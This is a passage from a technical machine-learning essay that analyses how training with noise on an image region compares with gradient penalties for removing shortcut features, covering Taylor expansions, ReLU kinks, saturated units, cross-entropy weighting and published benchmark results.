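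*Noise Injection Node Regularization for Robust Learning* (2022), which feeds noise into a network through an extra unit, uses the small-noise case to build intuition and acknowledges that its expansion is doubtful at the large noise levels of most interest. Pal and colleagues likewise prove their result for sufficiently small noise, but set the noise scale to 1 in their experiments with coloured digits. One of their network's internal numbers mostly encodes colour and has a correlation of about 0.72 with the label, so the noise on it has a standard deviation of about 0.72. Their training method encourages these internal numbers to have a spread of about 1. Noise of that size can therefore move an image much of the way from one colour to the other, so the improvement they report on digits with reversed colours may come more from large changes than from the local penalty in their theorem.

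*Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) compares two measures of sensitivity in networks that predict the effects of actions. One uses the derivatives at clean inputs, and the other uses the change in output after a small perturbation. Training with Gaussian noise lowered both measures in every task. The paper limits its conclusion to inputs close to those it tested, where the two measures should agree anyway.

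*Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar, 2025) studied how a two-layer network's first-layer weights change in a training step. Two components dominate the change. One reflects the model's remaining errors, and the other follows the direction in which the inputs vary most. Strong input noise suppressed the second component relative to the first, while a "Jacobian penalty" did the reverse. This might appear to show that noise and gradient penalties have opposite effects early in training.

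However, their penalty uses the derivatives of the output with respect to the *weights*, not the inputs. For a linear model f(x) = wᵀx, penalizing the input gradient, w, shrinks the weights, but penalizing the weight gradient, x, does nothing because training can't change x. The finding therefore doesn't conflict with the small-noise link and isn't evidence about penalties on the region gradient.

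### Rare changes are not small changes

*Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari, 2026) applies a Taylor expansion to much stronger perturbations. Its impulse noise turns each pixel black or white at random with probability q, which can be as high as 0.65. This is region replacement applied to scattered pixels over the whole image. Training uses noisy images in occasional epochs and clean images in the rest. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this reduced the error rate from 25.7% to 24.8% on clean images and from 52.6% to 49.3% on corrupted ones.

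They explain the benefit with a second-order expansion of the loss. Its first term is

$$q\,\big(\tfrac12-x\big)^\top\nabla_x\mathcal L$$

which they call Jacobian regularization. It appears because impulse noise moves pixels towards mid-grey on average. But this term isn't a penalty on the size of the gradient. It can be negative, and training can then lower it further by making the gradient *larger*. Wiemann and colleagues do show that the size of the gradient limits how large the term can be, but lowering a quantity doesn't necessarily lower its upper limit. Under squared loss the term vanishes when the model fits its targets, and the squared gradient appears in the next term, which they describe as a curvature penalty.

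They also drop the products of changes to different pixels, arguing that these scale with q² and average out over large batches. But q² is 0.42 at q = 0.65, and the products don't average to zero when neighbouring pixels are similar. For a black 16-pixel patch and an output that depends on its average shade, the dropped terms add up to about five times the total of the kept terms.

A more basic difficulty is that q is a probability, not a distance. Lowering it makes the changes rarer, but a black pixel that turns white still moves all the way from 0 to 1. For an output that depends on one black pixel, the exact average is

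$$(1-q)\,f(0)+\tfrac{q}{2}\big(f(0)+f(1)\big)$$

which contains no derivatives. If f is the cosine with ℓ = 0.125, the average output falls by 0.57q. The second-order expansion predicts a fall of 16q, although the cosine can never fall by more than 2. The error is just as large in proportion when q is tiny, so there is no noise level at which the expansion becomes accurate. The same is true of any method that replaces the region in only a small share of the training images.

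## Piecewise-linear networks: what a gradient misses at a kink

The formulas for larger noise use second and higher derivatives of the output. But a ReLU network's logits are linear between kinks, so these derivatives are zero at almost every image.

Each linear piece covers an *activation region*, a set of inputs for which the same hidden units are on. Inside one, the expansion is exact:

$$f(x+m\odot\epsilon)=f(x)+g^\top\epsilon$$

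But once the noise crosses a kink, the gradient at the training image gives no information about the slope on the other side.

### One unit, switched off at the data

Let r be the change in a patch's value, and let the output be ReLU(r − 1). At the training image, r = 0, so the ReLU is off and every derivative of the output with respect to r is zero.

Now add Gaussian noise, r = σz, where z is a standard normal variable with density φ, and Φ(t) is the probability that z is below t. The unit switches on when z exceeds 1/σ, and its output is then σz − 1. The average output is therefore

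$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(\sigma z-1)\big]=\int_{1/\sigma}^{\infty}(\sigma z-1)\,\varphi(z)\,dz=\sigma\,\varphi(1/\sigma)-\Phi(-1/\sigma)$$

because the integral of zφ(z) from any point upwards equals φ at that point.

| σ | Chance that the unit switches on | Average output | Taylor estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 | 0 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 0 |
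| 4 | 40% | 1.15 | 0 |

Adding more terms to the expansion doesn't help. For small σ the average is about σ³φ(1/σ), which shrinks faster than any power of σ, so every coefficient of its power series in σ is zero.

Near the kink, the gradient penalty changes abruptly while the effect of noise hardly changes. With σ = 1, the variance of the noisy output is 0.30 for a training image at r = 0.9 and 0.38 for one at r = 1.1. The penalty with λ = σ² is 0 at the first point and 1 at the second. *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* (Joo, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) shows the same problem in small ReLU networks, where kinks can make the gradients at two neighbouring inputs point in very different directions.

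### The curvature is still there on average

Suppose that a logit's slope increases by a at a kink, and that the training images are spread around the kink with density p. If an image lies at a distance t from the kink, on either side, noise raises its average output by

$$a\Big(\sigma\,\varphi(t/\sigma)-|t|\,\Phi(-|t|/\sigma)\Big)$$

To average over the images, multiply by p and integrate over t. Substituting u = t/σ gives

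$$a\,p\,\sigma^2\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\Big(\varphi(u)-|u|\,\Phi(-|u|)\Big)du=a\,p\,\sigma^2\left(1-\tfrac12\right)=\tfrac12\,a\,p\,\sigma^2$$

For example, if a = 10, p = 1 and σ = 0.1, noise raises the average output by 0.05. The increase scales with σ² because a fraction of about pσ of the images are close enough for the noise to reach the kink, and the output of each rises by about aσ.

A smooth function whose second derivative averages ap would have the same rise, ½σ²ap. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) makes this idea precise by treating the second derivative of ReLU as a Dirac delta, an infinitely narrow spike with an area of 1. Automatic differentiation, which computes derivatives in training, misses the spike because it evaluates them only at the images themselves, and almost no image lies exactly on a kink.

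Bishop's curvature term, σ²ρ tr H, therefore still contributes in ReLU networks. If the residual near the kink is ρ, the term averages ρapσ² over the training set, although computing it image by image would give zero. Ballyk and colleagues' local linearity condition must hold over the full range of the noise.

The formula also requires images at many different distances from the kink. In Decoy-MNIST, a unit that responds only to the patch receives ten different inputs. If its kink is midway between two training shades, the nearest image is about 0.05 away, and noise that moves the average shade by 0.01 almost never reaches the kink. If a unit also responds to the strokes, the shade at which it switches varies from digit to digit, so the distances are more spread out.

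### Why the penalty can't place a kink

Consider a network with one hidden layer, outgoing weights v<sub>j</sub>, incoming weights w<sub>j</sub> and biases c<sub>j</sub>:

$$f(x)=\sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j^\top x+c_j),\qquad g(x)=\sum_{j\text{ on at }x}v_j\,(m\odot w_j)$$

The biases affect the region gradient g only by determining which units are on. A small change in a bias almost never switches a unit at a training image, so the derivative of the penalty with respect to every bias is zero. The derivatives with respect to the weights of any unit that is off are also zero. In deeper ReLU networks, the bias derivatives are zero for the same reason. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) makes this point about small ReLU networks that read the internal state of a larger model. There, the gradient penalty trains neither the biases nor the part of the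 model that produces the internal state. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) treats the vanishing second derivatives as a convenience because they simplify computing the penalty.

For a single input, the kink is at −c<sub>j</sub>/w<sub>j</sub>, so the penalty can shift the kink of an active unit by changing w<sub>j</sub>, but that update does not depend on how far away the kink is. Ross and colleagues penalize gradients of log probabilities, which do depend on the biases of active units through the predicted probabilities. Even then, an image contributes nothing to the update of a unit that is off at that image.

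Region noise does give such a unit a training signal. Suppose the output is ReLU(r + c) with c = −1, the target is 0, and the noise in r has σ = 1. The noisy squared loss is 0.075, and its derivative with respect to c is twice the average output, or 0.167. Gradient descent therefore lowers c, which moves the kink away from the data. Once the kink is at a distance of 2, the loss is 0.006. With σ = 0.25, the derivative at c = −1 would be 0.000004, so noise moves a kink noticeably only while it is within a few standard deviations of the data. Replacing the patch with a large enough value would still switch the unit on.

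Penalizing the gradient at noisy copies of the image solves only part of the problem, because the penalty can shrink the unit's weights but gives no signal for adjusting its bias. With the kink at 1 and σ = 1, the slope is 1 on 16% of the copies and 0 on the rest. The average slope depends on the bias, with a derivative of φ(1) = 0.24. But on each copy the slope is locally constant in the bias, so automatic differentiation gives a derivative of zero, however many copies one averages. A loss on the outputs at noisy copies doesn't have this problem because the output, unlike the slope, is continuous at the kink.

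Searching for the largest gradient runs into the same difficulty. *Metrics for Deep Generative Models* (2017) notes that the derivative of a network's slopes is zero if its units are piecewise linear, so one can't optimize an input by following it. The search in Ghitu and colleagues' Adv-R4 would therefore have no direction to follow on the logits of a ReLU network. Rand-R4 doesn't need a direction because it tries random points.

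### Rounding off the kink

*Softplus* is a smooth version of ReLU with an adjustable sharpness β:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(a)=\frac1\beta\ln\big(1+e^{\beta a}\big)$$

Softplus with parameter β approaches ReLU as β grows. Its second derivative is never more than β/4, so a smaller β means a gentler bend. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, used softplus to get around ReLU's zero second derivatives. They looked for barely visible changes to photographs that would make a network's gradient map match an arbitrary target without changing its outputs. They searched with softplus units, then tested the altered photographs on the original ReLU network. The gradient maps closely matched their targets, and the median change in the outputs was around 0.001. So a trained network's gradient can change drastically over a very short distance,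 even when its output barely changes.

With softplus, a gradient penalty at the training image responds to a nearby kink. In the example with the kink at 1, the slope at the data becomes 1/(1 + e<sup>β</sup>), which is 0.27 for β = 1, 0.007 for β = 5 and 0.00005 for β = 10. This slope depends on the bias, so the penalty can move the kink. But β has to be small enough for the rounded part to reach the image, and a small β also smooths the network's response to the strokes.

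One can also replace ReLU with a smooth approximation after training. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) does this because methods based on the Hessian can't detect any interactions between inputs in a ReLU network, and *H-Sets* (2026) still does it for the same purpose. This helps measure a network's curvature but doesn't change what the network learned from a penalty during training.

Averaging over noise rounds off kinks too. If a unit's input is h and the noise adds Gaussian variation of standard deviation τ to it, the unit's average output is

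$$S_\tau(h)=h\,\Phi(h/\tau)+\tau\,\varphi(h/\tau)$$

which is smooth, with a slope equal to the probability that the unit is on. Dombrowski and colleagues' 2019 paper proves that for a single unit, noise from a slightly different bell-shaped distribution gives exactly the slope of softplus. Gaussian noise with τ ≈ 1.74/β gives nearly the same curve near the kink, though not far from it. In the example with σ = 0.25, the matching softplus gives an output of 0.00014 at the data, 77 times the true average. Replacing every ReLU in a deep network with softplus is also not the same as averaging the network over input noise, because the average of a nonlinear function isn't the function of the average.

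For squared loss, the effect of noise separates exactly into two parts at any σ:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f_{\text{noisy}}-y)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}f_{\text{noisy}}-y\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}[f_{\text{noisy}}]$$

With one hidden layer, averaging the output over the noise replaces each ReLU with its smoothed version S<sub>τ</sub>, where τ is σ times the length of the unit's region weights. The output's variance acts as a penalty on the outgoing weights. Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, reach a similar result for large networks with a random, fixed first layer. Training on many noisy copies is equivalent to training on the clean data with a new activation function and a weighted penalty on the squared outgoing weights. Their analysis covers Gaussian inputs with noise on every input, and relies on a conjecture supported by simulations.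 Because the first layer is fixed, noise cannot move the kinks in their model.

### Heo and colleagues' Proposition 2

Heo and colleagues try to extend their argument about smoothness from Gaussian processes to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They assume that the region gradient is exactly zero at every training image. If the region then changes by Δx, they claim that

$$|f(x+\Delta x)-f(x)|=\Theta\Big(\big(\|v\|^2+\|W\|_F^2\big)\,\|\Delta x\|\Big)$$

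where W contains all the incoming weights. Read literally, Θ means that the change in output is at least one constant multiple of the right-hand side and at most another.

Their proof sorts the hidden units into four groups by whether each is on before and after the change, then applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives only an upper bound. The lower bound is false. For example, ReLU(r − 1) has zero slope at r = 0, and its output doesn't change until r passes 1.

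The upper limit is correct, but it has nothing to do with the penalty. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so

$$|f(x+\Delta x)-f(x)|\;\le\;\sum_j|v_j|\,|w_j^\top\Delta x|\;\le\;\tfrac12\big(\|v\|^2+\|W\|_F^2\big)\,\|\Delta x\|$$

for any network of this kind, whatever its region gradient.

Using the zero gradient gives an exact result. The units that are on at the training image have region slopes that add up to zero, so only units that switch can change the output. If h<sub>j</sub> is the input to unit j after the change, then

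$$f(x+\Delta x)-f(x)=\sum_{j\text{ switched}}v_j\,|h_j|$$

Each unit that switches contributes its outgoing weight times the amount by which its input has passed zero. In a one-hidden-layer network, a successful gradient penalty is therefore enough if no unit switches between the training patch and any patch the model will be given. Otherwise, something besides the penalty must keep the contributions small or make them cancel. Weight decay makes them smaller, which Dombrowski and colleagues' 2020 paper describes as flattening the angles between the linear pieces. This supports Heo and colleagues' view that the penalty may need help from smoothing, but not their claim that the output must change in proportion to the weights.

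### Measuring roughness from differences in slope

Since second derivatives are useless here, LeJeune, Balestriero and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Rugosity Regularization via Data Augmentation*, compare the slopes at two points a distance η apart:

$$\frac{\nabla f(x+\eta u)-\nabla f(x)}{\eta}$$

Here u is a direction of length 1. They average the square of this quantity's size over directions and training images, and call this measure of roughness *rugosity*. For a single input with one kink, a step of η crosses the kink with probability pη, and the quantity is then a/η. Its average absolute value is pa, the same average curvature that appears in the noise formula. Its average square is pa²/η, which grows without limit as η shrinks, so squared rugosities are comparable only at the same step size.

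LeJeune and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without shifting the training images by up to four pixels and flipping them. These changes affect the whole image, so they compare only loosely to changing a patch. For a residual network on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), they reduced squared rugosity from 0.43 to 0.10 on the training images and raised test accuracy from 84.9% to 91.0%. However, the average size of the gradient at the training images rose slightly, from 105.0 to 107.3. So training on altered images can straighten a network's response without flattening it at the original images.

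In contrast, a plain convolutional network's squared rugosity on CIFAR-10 was practically zero at the training images but about 0.1 at the test images, with or without the altered images. Measuring kinks only around the training data would have made this network look almost linear.

They also tried penalizing rugosity directly. The penalty reduced rugosity and left training accuracy almost perfect, but it didn't improve test accuracy, and a stronger penalty made test accuracy worse. The altered images evidently provide something that straightening the function doesn't.

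### How far away the kinks are

Recent measurements suggest that kinks can be very close to an image compared with the size of a realistic change. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) counted how many units' switching boundaries pass through a small neighbourhood of each input, defined by 12 directions. In a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, they found about 48 such boundaries within a radius of 0.005. Turning the patch of a 7 into the patch of a 3 moves an image by about 1.6, more than 300 times that radius. This comparison is rough because the network and images are different, but a change of that size would probably cross a great many boundaries.

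Crossing many kinks doesn't necessarily change the slope much. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that many of a trained network's linear regions have similar linear functions, so counting regions can overstate how nonlinear the network is. The comparison between noise and the penalty depends on the size of the slope changes as well as their number.

The distances also change during training. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) defines a density of kinks around the data, much like p above but summed over all units. When Patel and Montúfar trained a four-layer network on 1,000 handwritten digits, the density and the average gradient both fell late in training, and the network became more resistant to adversarial attacks. They connect this with earlier findings that ReLU classifiers can become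 flat near the data, with kinks concentrated around the boundaries between classes. Fahradyan and colleagues saw boundaries move away from the data in several kinds of network. They attribute this to a few unusually large internal values, which keep the inputs of other units far from zero.

The effect of weight decay is less clear. Patel and Montúfar typically found fewer kinks near the data with stronger weight decay, but Fahradyan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that it delays the late movement of kinks away from the data.

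Moving the kinks farther from the training inputs extends the range over which small noise and the gradient penalty agree, but it doesn't remove the network's dependence on larger changes. Suppose a unit's kink moves from 0.1 to 0.3 away from the training shade of a 7. Noise that shifts the whole patch with σ = 0.1 would cross the kink 16% of the time before the move and 0.1% of the time after. The patch of a 3 is 0.39 away in the same direction, so replacing the 7's patch with the 3's would switch the unit on in both cases.

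## Confident predictions and saturated units

A ReLU unit that is off at a training image has a slope of exactly zero there. A smooth unit near its limit has a slope that is nonzero but can be so small that a gradient penalty has almost no effect. This is called *saturation*, and it can also happen to an output.

### A stronger detector with a smaller gradient

Let r be the strength of some feature in the region, with r = 1 in the training image and r = 0 when the feature is absent. Suppose a hidden unit detects the feature by computing tanh(kr), which levels off at −1 and 1. Its slope is k/cosh²(kr).

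| k | Slope at r = 1 | Change in output when the feature is removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.0009 | 1.00 |

The slope at r = 1 is largest when k is about 0.77. Below that value, the penalty pushes k towards zero, as intended. Above it, gradient descent on the penalty raises k, so the network can lower its penalty by relying more on the region.

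The penalty could also shrink the weight b that passes the unit's output to the next layer, but it hardly does so once the unit has saturated. At b = 1, the derivative of the squared slope of b·tanh(kr) with respect to b is 0.35 when k = 1 and only 0.0000016 when k = 5. Small noise doesn't help either, because with σ = 0.1, r = 0 is ten standard deviations away.

A classifier's probabilities saturate in the same way, even if all its hidden units are linear. With two classes, let z again be the correct class's logit minus the other's, or *margin*. The probability of the correct class is then

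$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}=\tfrac12\Big(1+\tanh\frac z2\Big)$$

### What small noise penalizes under cross-entropy

The cross-entropy loss on one image is ln(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). Its first derivative with respect to z is −(1 − p), and its second is p(1 − p). The second derivative is the weight on the squared gradient in the earlier formula for noisy cross-entropy. If the margin is linear over the range of the noise, the curvature term in that formula disappears. With g = m ⊙ ∇z for the region gradient of the margin, the average loss is then

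$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[\text{noisy loss}]=\ln(1+e^{-z})+\tfrac12\,\sigma^2\,p(1-p)\,\|g\|^2+\ldots$$

Under squared loss, every image's squared gradient has the same weight. Here the weight on the squared gradient of z is p(1 − p), which is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. Bishop gives the same result in terms of the probability's gradient, with a weight of 1/(p(1 − p)). The two forms are equal because ∇p = p(1 − p)∇z.

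Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) point out in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* that in logistic regression, where z is linear in the inputs, this term favors confident predictions as well as small weights. This is a problem when the goal is to remove a shortcut, because a model can easily become confident by using a patch that always matches the label.

For more than two classes, Camuto and colleagues derive a formula that we can rewrite as

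$$\tfrac12\,\sigma^2\sum_j p_j\,\|g_j-\bar g\|^2,\qquad \bar g=\sum_j p_j\,g_j$$

where p<sub>j</sub> is the probability of class j and g<sub>j</sub> is the region gradient of its logit. The term measures how much the logits' gradients differ from one another. If the patch raises every logit equally, the term is zero, as it should be, because the probabilities don't change. Their simplified version for classifiers replaces the sum with Σ p<sub>j</sub>(1 − p<sub>j</sub>)‖g<sub>j</sub>‖², which leaves out the products of different logits' gradients. With two classes, this gives half the correct value when the gradients are equal and opposite, and a positive value instead of zero when they are identical.

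### Which output to differentiate

A gradient penalty also weights images differently depending on which output's gradient it penalizes. With two classes, every output is a function of z, so the squared gradient of an output over the region is ‖g‖² times the square of that output's derivative with respect to z.

| Method | Weight on ‖g‖² | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise (times ½σ²) | p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0099 |
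| Penalty on the logit margin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty on the probability | p²(1 − p)² | 0.0625 | 0.0081 | 0.0001 |
| Penalty on the loss | (1 − p)² | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Penalty on the summed log probabilities | (1 − 2p)² | 0 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

(If p is instead the probability of a fixed class and t is 1 or 0 according to the label, the weight for the loss is (p − t)².)

The last row is the original penalty of Ross and colleagues. The derivative of the sum ln p + ln(1 − p) with respect to z is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. This penalty is therefore zero at p = 0.5, where noise has its greatest weight, and has nearly its full weight at p = 0.99, where noise has almost none. No λ makes the two match at both values of p, so the original penalty differs from the small-noise penalty even to leading order.

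The mismatch may help remove a shortcut. On confident predictions, the original penalty nearly penalizes the logit margin, so it keeps working after the effect of small noise has faded. This could be why log probabilities worked better than probabilities in Ross and colleagues' tests. They also tried using the log probability of the predicted class alone, which has a weight of only 0.0001 at p = 0.99. This version performed comparably, though the original sum was slightly more stable. The two should have differed a great deal if the weights on confident images decided the outcome. Perhaps the penalty has much of its effect early in training, before predictions become confident.

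With K classes, the region gradient of the summed log probabilities is

$$K\Big(\frac1K\sum_j g_j-\sum_j p_j\,g_j\Big)$$

This is zero whenever the model gives every class the same probability. It can also be zero when the model is confident. Suppose a network assigns nearly all its probability to 7, and brightening the patch raises the logit for 3, lowers the logit for 1 by the same amount, and doesn't change the others. The plain average of the gradients is then zero, and the average weighted by probability is very nearly zero. The penalty is therefore close to zero, even though a large enough change in the patch could make 3 the top class.

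In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) compared logits with summed log probabilities. Their method penalizes the gradient along a direction in a hidden layer that represents an unwanted concept, such as a timestamp inserted into photographs. In their tests on one type of image network, VGG-16, logits gave more stable results. Log probabilities did well on hand X-rays with altered brightness but failed to remove the network's dependence on the timestamp. The timestamp tests used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so the factor K may have made the penalty's strength vary greatly between images, but they didn't test this explanation.

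Adding up the logits before differentiating has its own problem. If the patch raises one logit and lowers another equally, their gradients cancel, although the margin between them changes by twice as much as either. Dreyer and colleagues therefore give each logit a random sign s<sub>j</sub> = ±1 for each image. Products of different signs average to zero, so

$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big\|\sum_j s_j\,g_j\Big\|^2=\sum_j\|g_j\|^2$$

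and nothing cancels on average. This improved their results slightly. It also penalizes changes that raise every logit equally, which is stricter than necessary.

### Errors in both directions

The formula for the noisy loss is accurate only if the second derivative p(1 − p) is roughly constant over the range of the noise. Suppose the noise gives the margin a standard deviation of 5. For an image with a margin of 5, the formula predicts an added loss of 0.083, but the actual figure is 0.49. For an image with a margin of 0, it predicts 3.13, but the actual figure is 1.43.

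A quadratic approximation can err in either direction because the loss is nearly straight on both sides of a bend at z = 0. If the quadratic is fitted at the bend, it keeps curving upwards where the loss straightens out, so it overestimates the loss. Fitting it on the flat side misses the bend and underestimates the loss. Wager and colleagues give the same graphical explanation.

The underestimate can reverse what the penalty rewards. Suppose the margin depends only on the region, with z = kr and r = 1 in training, and we add noise with σ = 1 to r.

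| k | Clean loss | Added loss, predicted | Added loss, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.098 | 0.094 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.210 | 0.229 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.083 | 0.489 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.002 | 0.873 |

With actual noise, the total loss is lowest when k is about 2 and rises if the model relies more on the region. If the predicted penalty replaces the noise, the total loss falls towards zero as k grows, so training would keep strengthening the shortcut.

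The approximation worked much better in Wager and colleagues' experiments with *dropout*, which sets random input features to zero and scales up the rest to keep the average unchanged. They classified newsgroup posts by logistic regression, with 22,000 features and 1,000 examples. The predicted and actual penalties stayed close for most of training and separated slightly as the model became very confident. Training with the predicted penalty also gave results similar to those of dropout. The reversal isn't inevitable, but it is most likely for a feature that produces large margins by itself, which is the kind that concerns us here.

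### Does the expansion converge?

*On approximating dropout noise injection* (Schluter, 2019) makes the more basic objection that, for dropout, the Taylor series behind the approximation doesn't converge in general, so conclusions drawn from it are "ill-founded". According to the paper's Theorem 2, the series converges only if the noise changes the logit by less than 2π (about 6.28).

That limit is wrong for almost every margin. A Taylor series converges up to the nearest point in the complex plane where the function breaks down. The loss ln(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) breaks down where e<sup>−z</sup> = −1, and the nearest such points are z = iπ and z = −iπ. From a real margin z, their distance is

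$$\sqrt{z^2+\pi^2}$$

This radius is 3.1 at a margin of 0, 5.9 at 5 and 10.5 at 10. It equals 2π only at margins of about ±5.4. The proof sets p = 1 before taking the limit that determines the radius, but p never reaches 1 at a finite logit. As p approaches 1, the true radius grows without bound.

The correction weakens one of the paper's arguments. Schluter notes that dropout can bring a large logit close to zero. But moving from z to 0 is a change of |z|, which is always within the true radius. If dropout removes each feature with a probability of ½ or less, the logit can leave the radius only when some features' contributions have opposite signs. For example, if two features contribute 10 and −5, the logit is 5. Dropout with probability ½ can remove the first and double the second, which gives −10, a change of 15 against a radius of 5.9. At higher probabilities, scaling up the remaining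 features can be enough by itself. With a probability of 0.9, dropout scales a single feature's contribution from 1 to 10 whenever it keeps that feature, a change of 9 against a radius of 3.3.

The accuracy of the second-order approximation depends on whether the noise often moves the logit to a place where the loss curves differently, not on whether the series converges. If the margin is 5 and the noise moves it up or down by 5 with equal probability, the series converges, but the second-order term predicts an added loss of 0.083 when the true value is 0.34. With Gaussian noise, the series for the average loss diverges for every σ above zero, because the noise occasionally produces changes of any size. Yet at a margin of 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in the logit, the second-order term gives 0.125, close to the true value of 0.113.

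### Do trained networks use saturation to lower the penalty?

Ross's thesis tested *distillation* as a defense against adversarial attacks. This method trains a network with its logits divided by a temperature (here 50), then removes the division, which makes the logits 50 times larger. The gradient of the loss for the correct label became so small that computer arithmetic rounded it to zero, and attacks that followed it left many images unchanged. For other labels, the gradient was orders of magnitude larger than in any other model tested, and attacks that followed it succeeded. This pattern is consistent with the two-class formulas, where the weight on ‖g‖² is (1 − p)² for the correct label and p² for the wrong one. A penalty on the loss gradient can therefore be tiny while the logits remain very sensitive to the input.

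However, networks that Ross trained with a penalty on the loss gradient over the whole image did not reach this state. They gave the other classes higher probabilities than the distilled networks did, and their gradients for correct and incorrect labels had similar sizes. This is only indirect evidence about a penalty on one region, because a penalty on the whole image also limits the network's sensitivity to the core features.

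In a small experiment in the thesis, however, a penalty much larger than the cross-entropy led a network with ten hidden units and two-dimensional inputs to solutions with zero gradients in some areas, usually near the edges of the training data. This suggests another reason not to set λ too high. Penalizing the Hessian instead gave more sensible results.

### Three remedies

Penalizing the logit margin removes the saturation caused by converting logits into probabilities. It also avoids the rounding that occurs in single-precision arithmetic, where a probability becomes exactly 1 at a margin of about 17 and its computed gradient becomes exactly zero. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same failure in adversarial attacks and recommends using logits, except in Bayesian networks that average probabilities over many sets of weights, where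 logits would distort the gradient.

In *GradMask*, Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019) train on medical scans and penalize the input gradient of the difference between two outputs everywhere outside the lesion. They reason that a change that affects both classes alike isn't overfitting. Average test AUC (the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) rose on three datasets, including from 0.809 to 0.836 for liver scans, but fell from 0.826 to 0.798 for brain tumors. They compared the method only with ordinary training, so the results don't show whether penalizing the difference works better than penalizing a single output. They also don't specify whether the outputs are logits. If they are probabilities, their difference saturates too.

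Using logits does nothing about saturated hidden units. If the logit itself is tanh(5r), its slope at r = 1 is still 0.0009.

Another remedy is to normalize the gradient, for example by dividing the squared region gradient by the squared gradient over the whole image. With two classes, this cancels the factor that depends on p, so the choice of output to differentiate no longer matters, unless the gradient is zero and the ratio is undefined. But normalizing doesn't reveal a saturated hidden unit if the core features still have an ordinary slope. For the logit tanh(5r) + 0.2c at r = c = 1, the region's share of the squared gradient is 0.002%, although removing the region feature changes the logit five times as much as removing the core feature c. Dreyer and colleagues tried a normalized penalty based on cosine similarity and found no significant advantage over the squared or absolute gradient.

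The remaining option is to change the region enough to leave the flat part, which works for both hidden units and outputs. For the unit tanh(5r), noise with σ = 1 makes r negative in 16% of draws, which reverses the sign of the output. A penalty that adds up gradients along a path to r = 0 would also detect the change. Replacing r is more direct. If r is set to 1 or −1 at random, regardless of the label, in the example with z = kr, the average loss is 2.51 at k = 5 and reaches its minimum of 0.69 at k = 0, so training removes the dependence instead of strengthening it.

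## What trained models show

Heo and colleagues trained networks with both approaches on four datasets. One is their harder version of Decoy-MNIST, in which the decoy fills half the image. Another contains photographs of healthy and diseased plant leaves, where the misleading region is the nutrient solution behind the leaf, and a constant average colour replaces this background in the test images. The other two are the ISIC skin photographs and about 600 photographs from six classes of Salient ImageNet, which has masks for the core features.

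They compared ordinary training with seven methods: the gradient penalty, a penalty on a different measure of the region's importance (CDEP), additive region noise, worst-case perturbation by gradient search, worst-case perturbation by interval bounds, and each worst-case method combined with the gradient penalty. They chose settings by accuracy on validation images and ran each method with three random seeds on the digit, plant and skin datasets. The table leaves out CDEP, which did no better than ordinary training on the digits. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent.

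| Method | Digits | Plants | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.1 / 10.5 | 71.3 / 54.8 | 77.3 / 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 / 46.2 | 72.4 / 68.2 | 76.4 / 60.2 |
| Additive noise | 29.5 / 19.5 | 76.3 / 64.5 | 77.1 / 55.2 |
| Worst-case search | 67.6 / 51.4 | 79.8 / 78.5 | 78.7 / 64.4 |
| Interval bounds | 68.1 / 47.6 | 76.6 / 73.8 | 75.1 / 64.2 |
| Worst-case search + penalty | 96.9 / 95.8 | 79.4 / 76.7 | 79.6 / 67.5 |
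| Interval bounds + penalty | 96.9 / 95.0 | 81.7 / 80.1 | 78.4 / 65.2 |

On the digits, the penalty beats noise by 43 points of average accuracy. On the plants, noise has higher average accuracy and the penalty has higher worst-group accuracy, each by about 4 points. Heo and colleagues suggest that the misleading cues in the plant backgrounds are unstable enough for simple noise to destroy them. The decoys in the digit images survive noise because every pixel in half the image points to the label. On the skin images, the two methods' worst-group accuracies differ by 5 points, less than their standard deviations of 6.6 and 7.4 points, so neither is clearly better.

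### Unequal strengths

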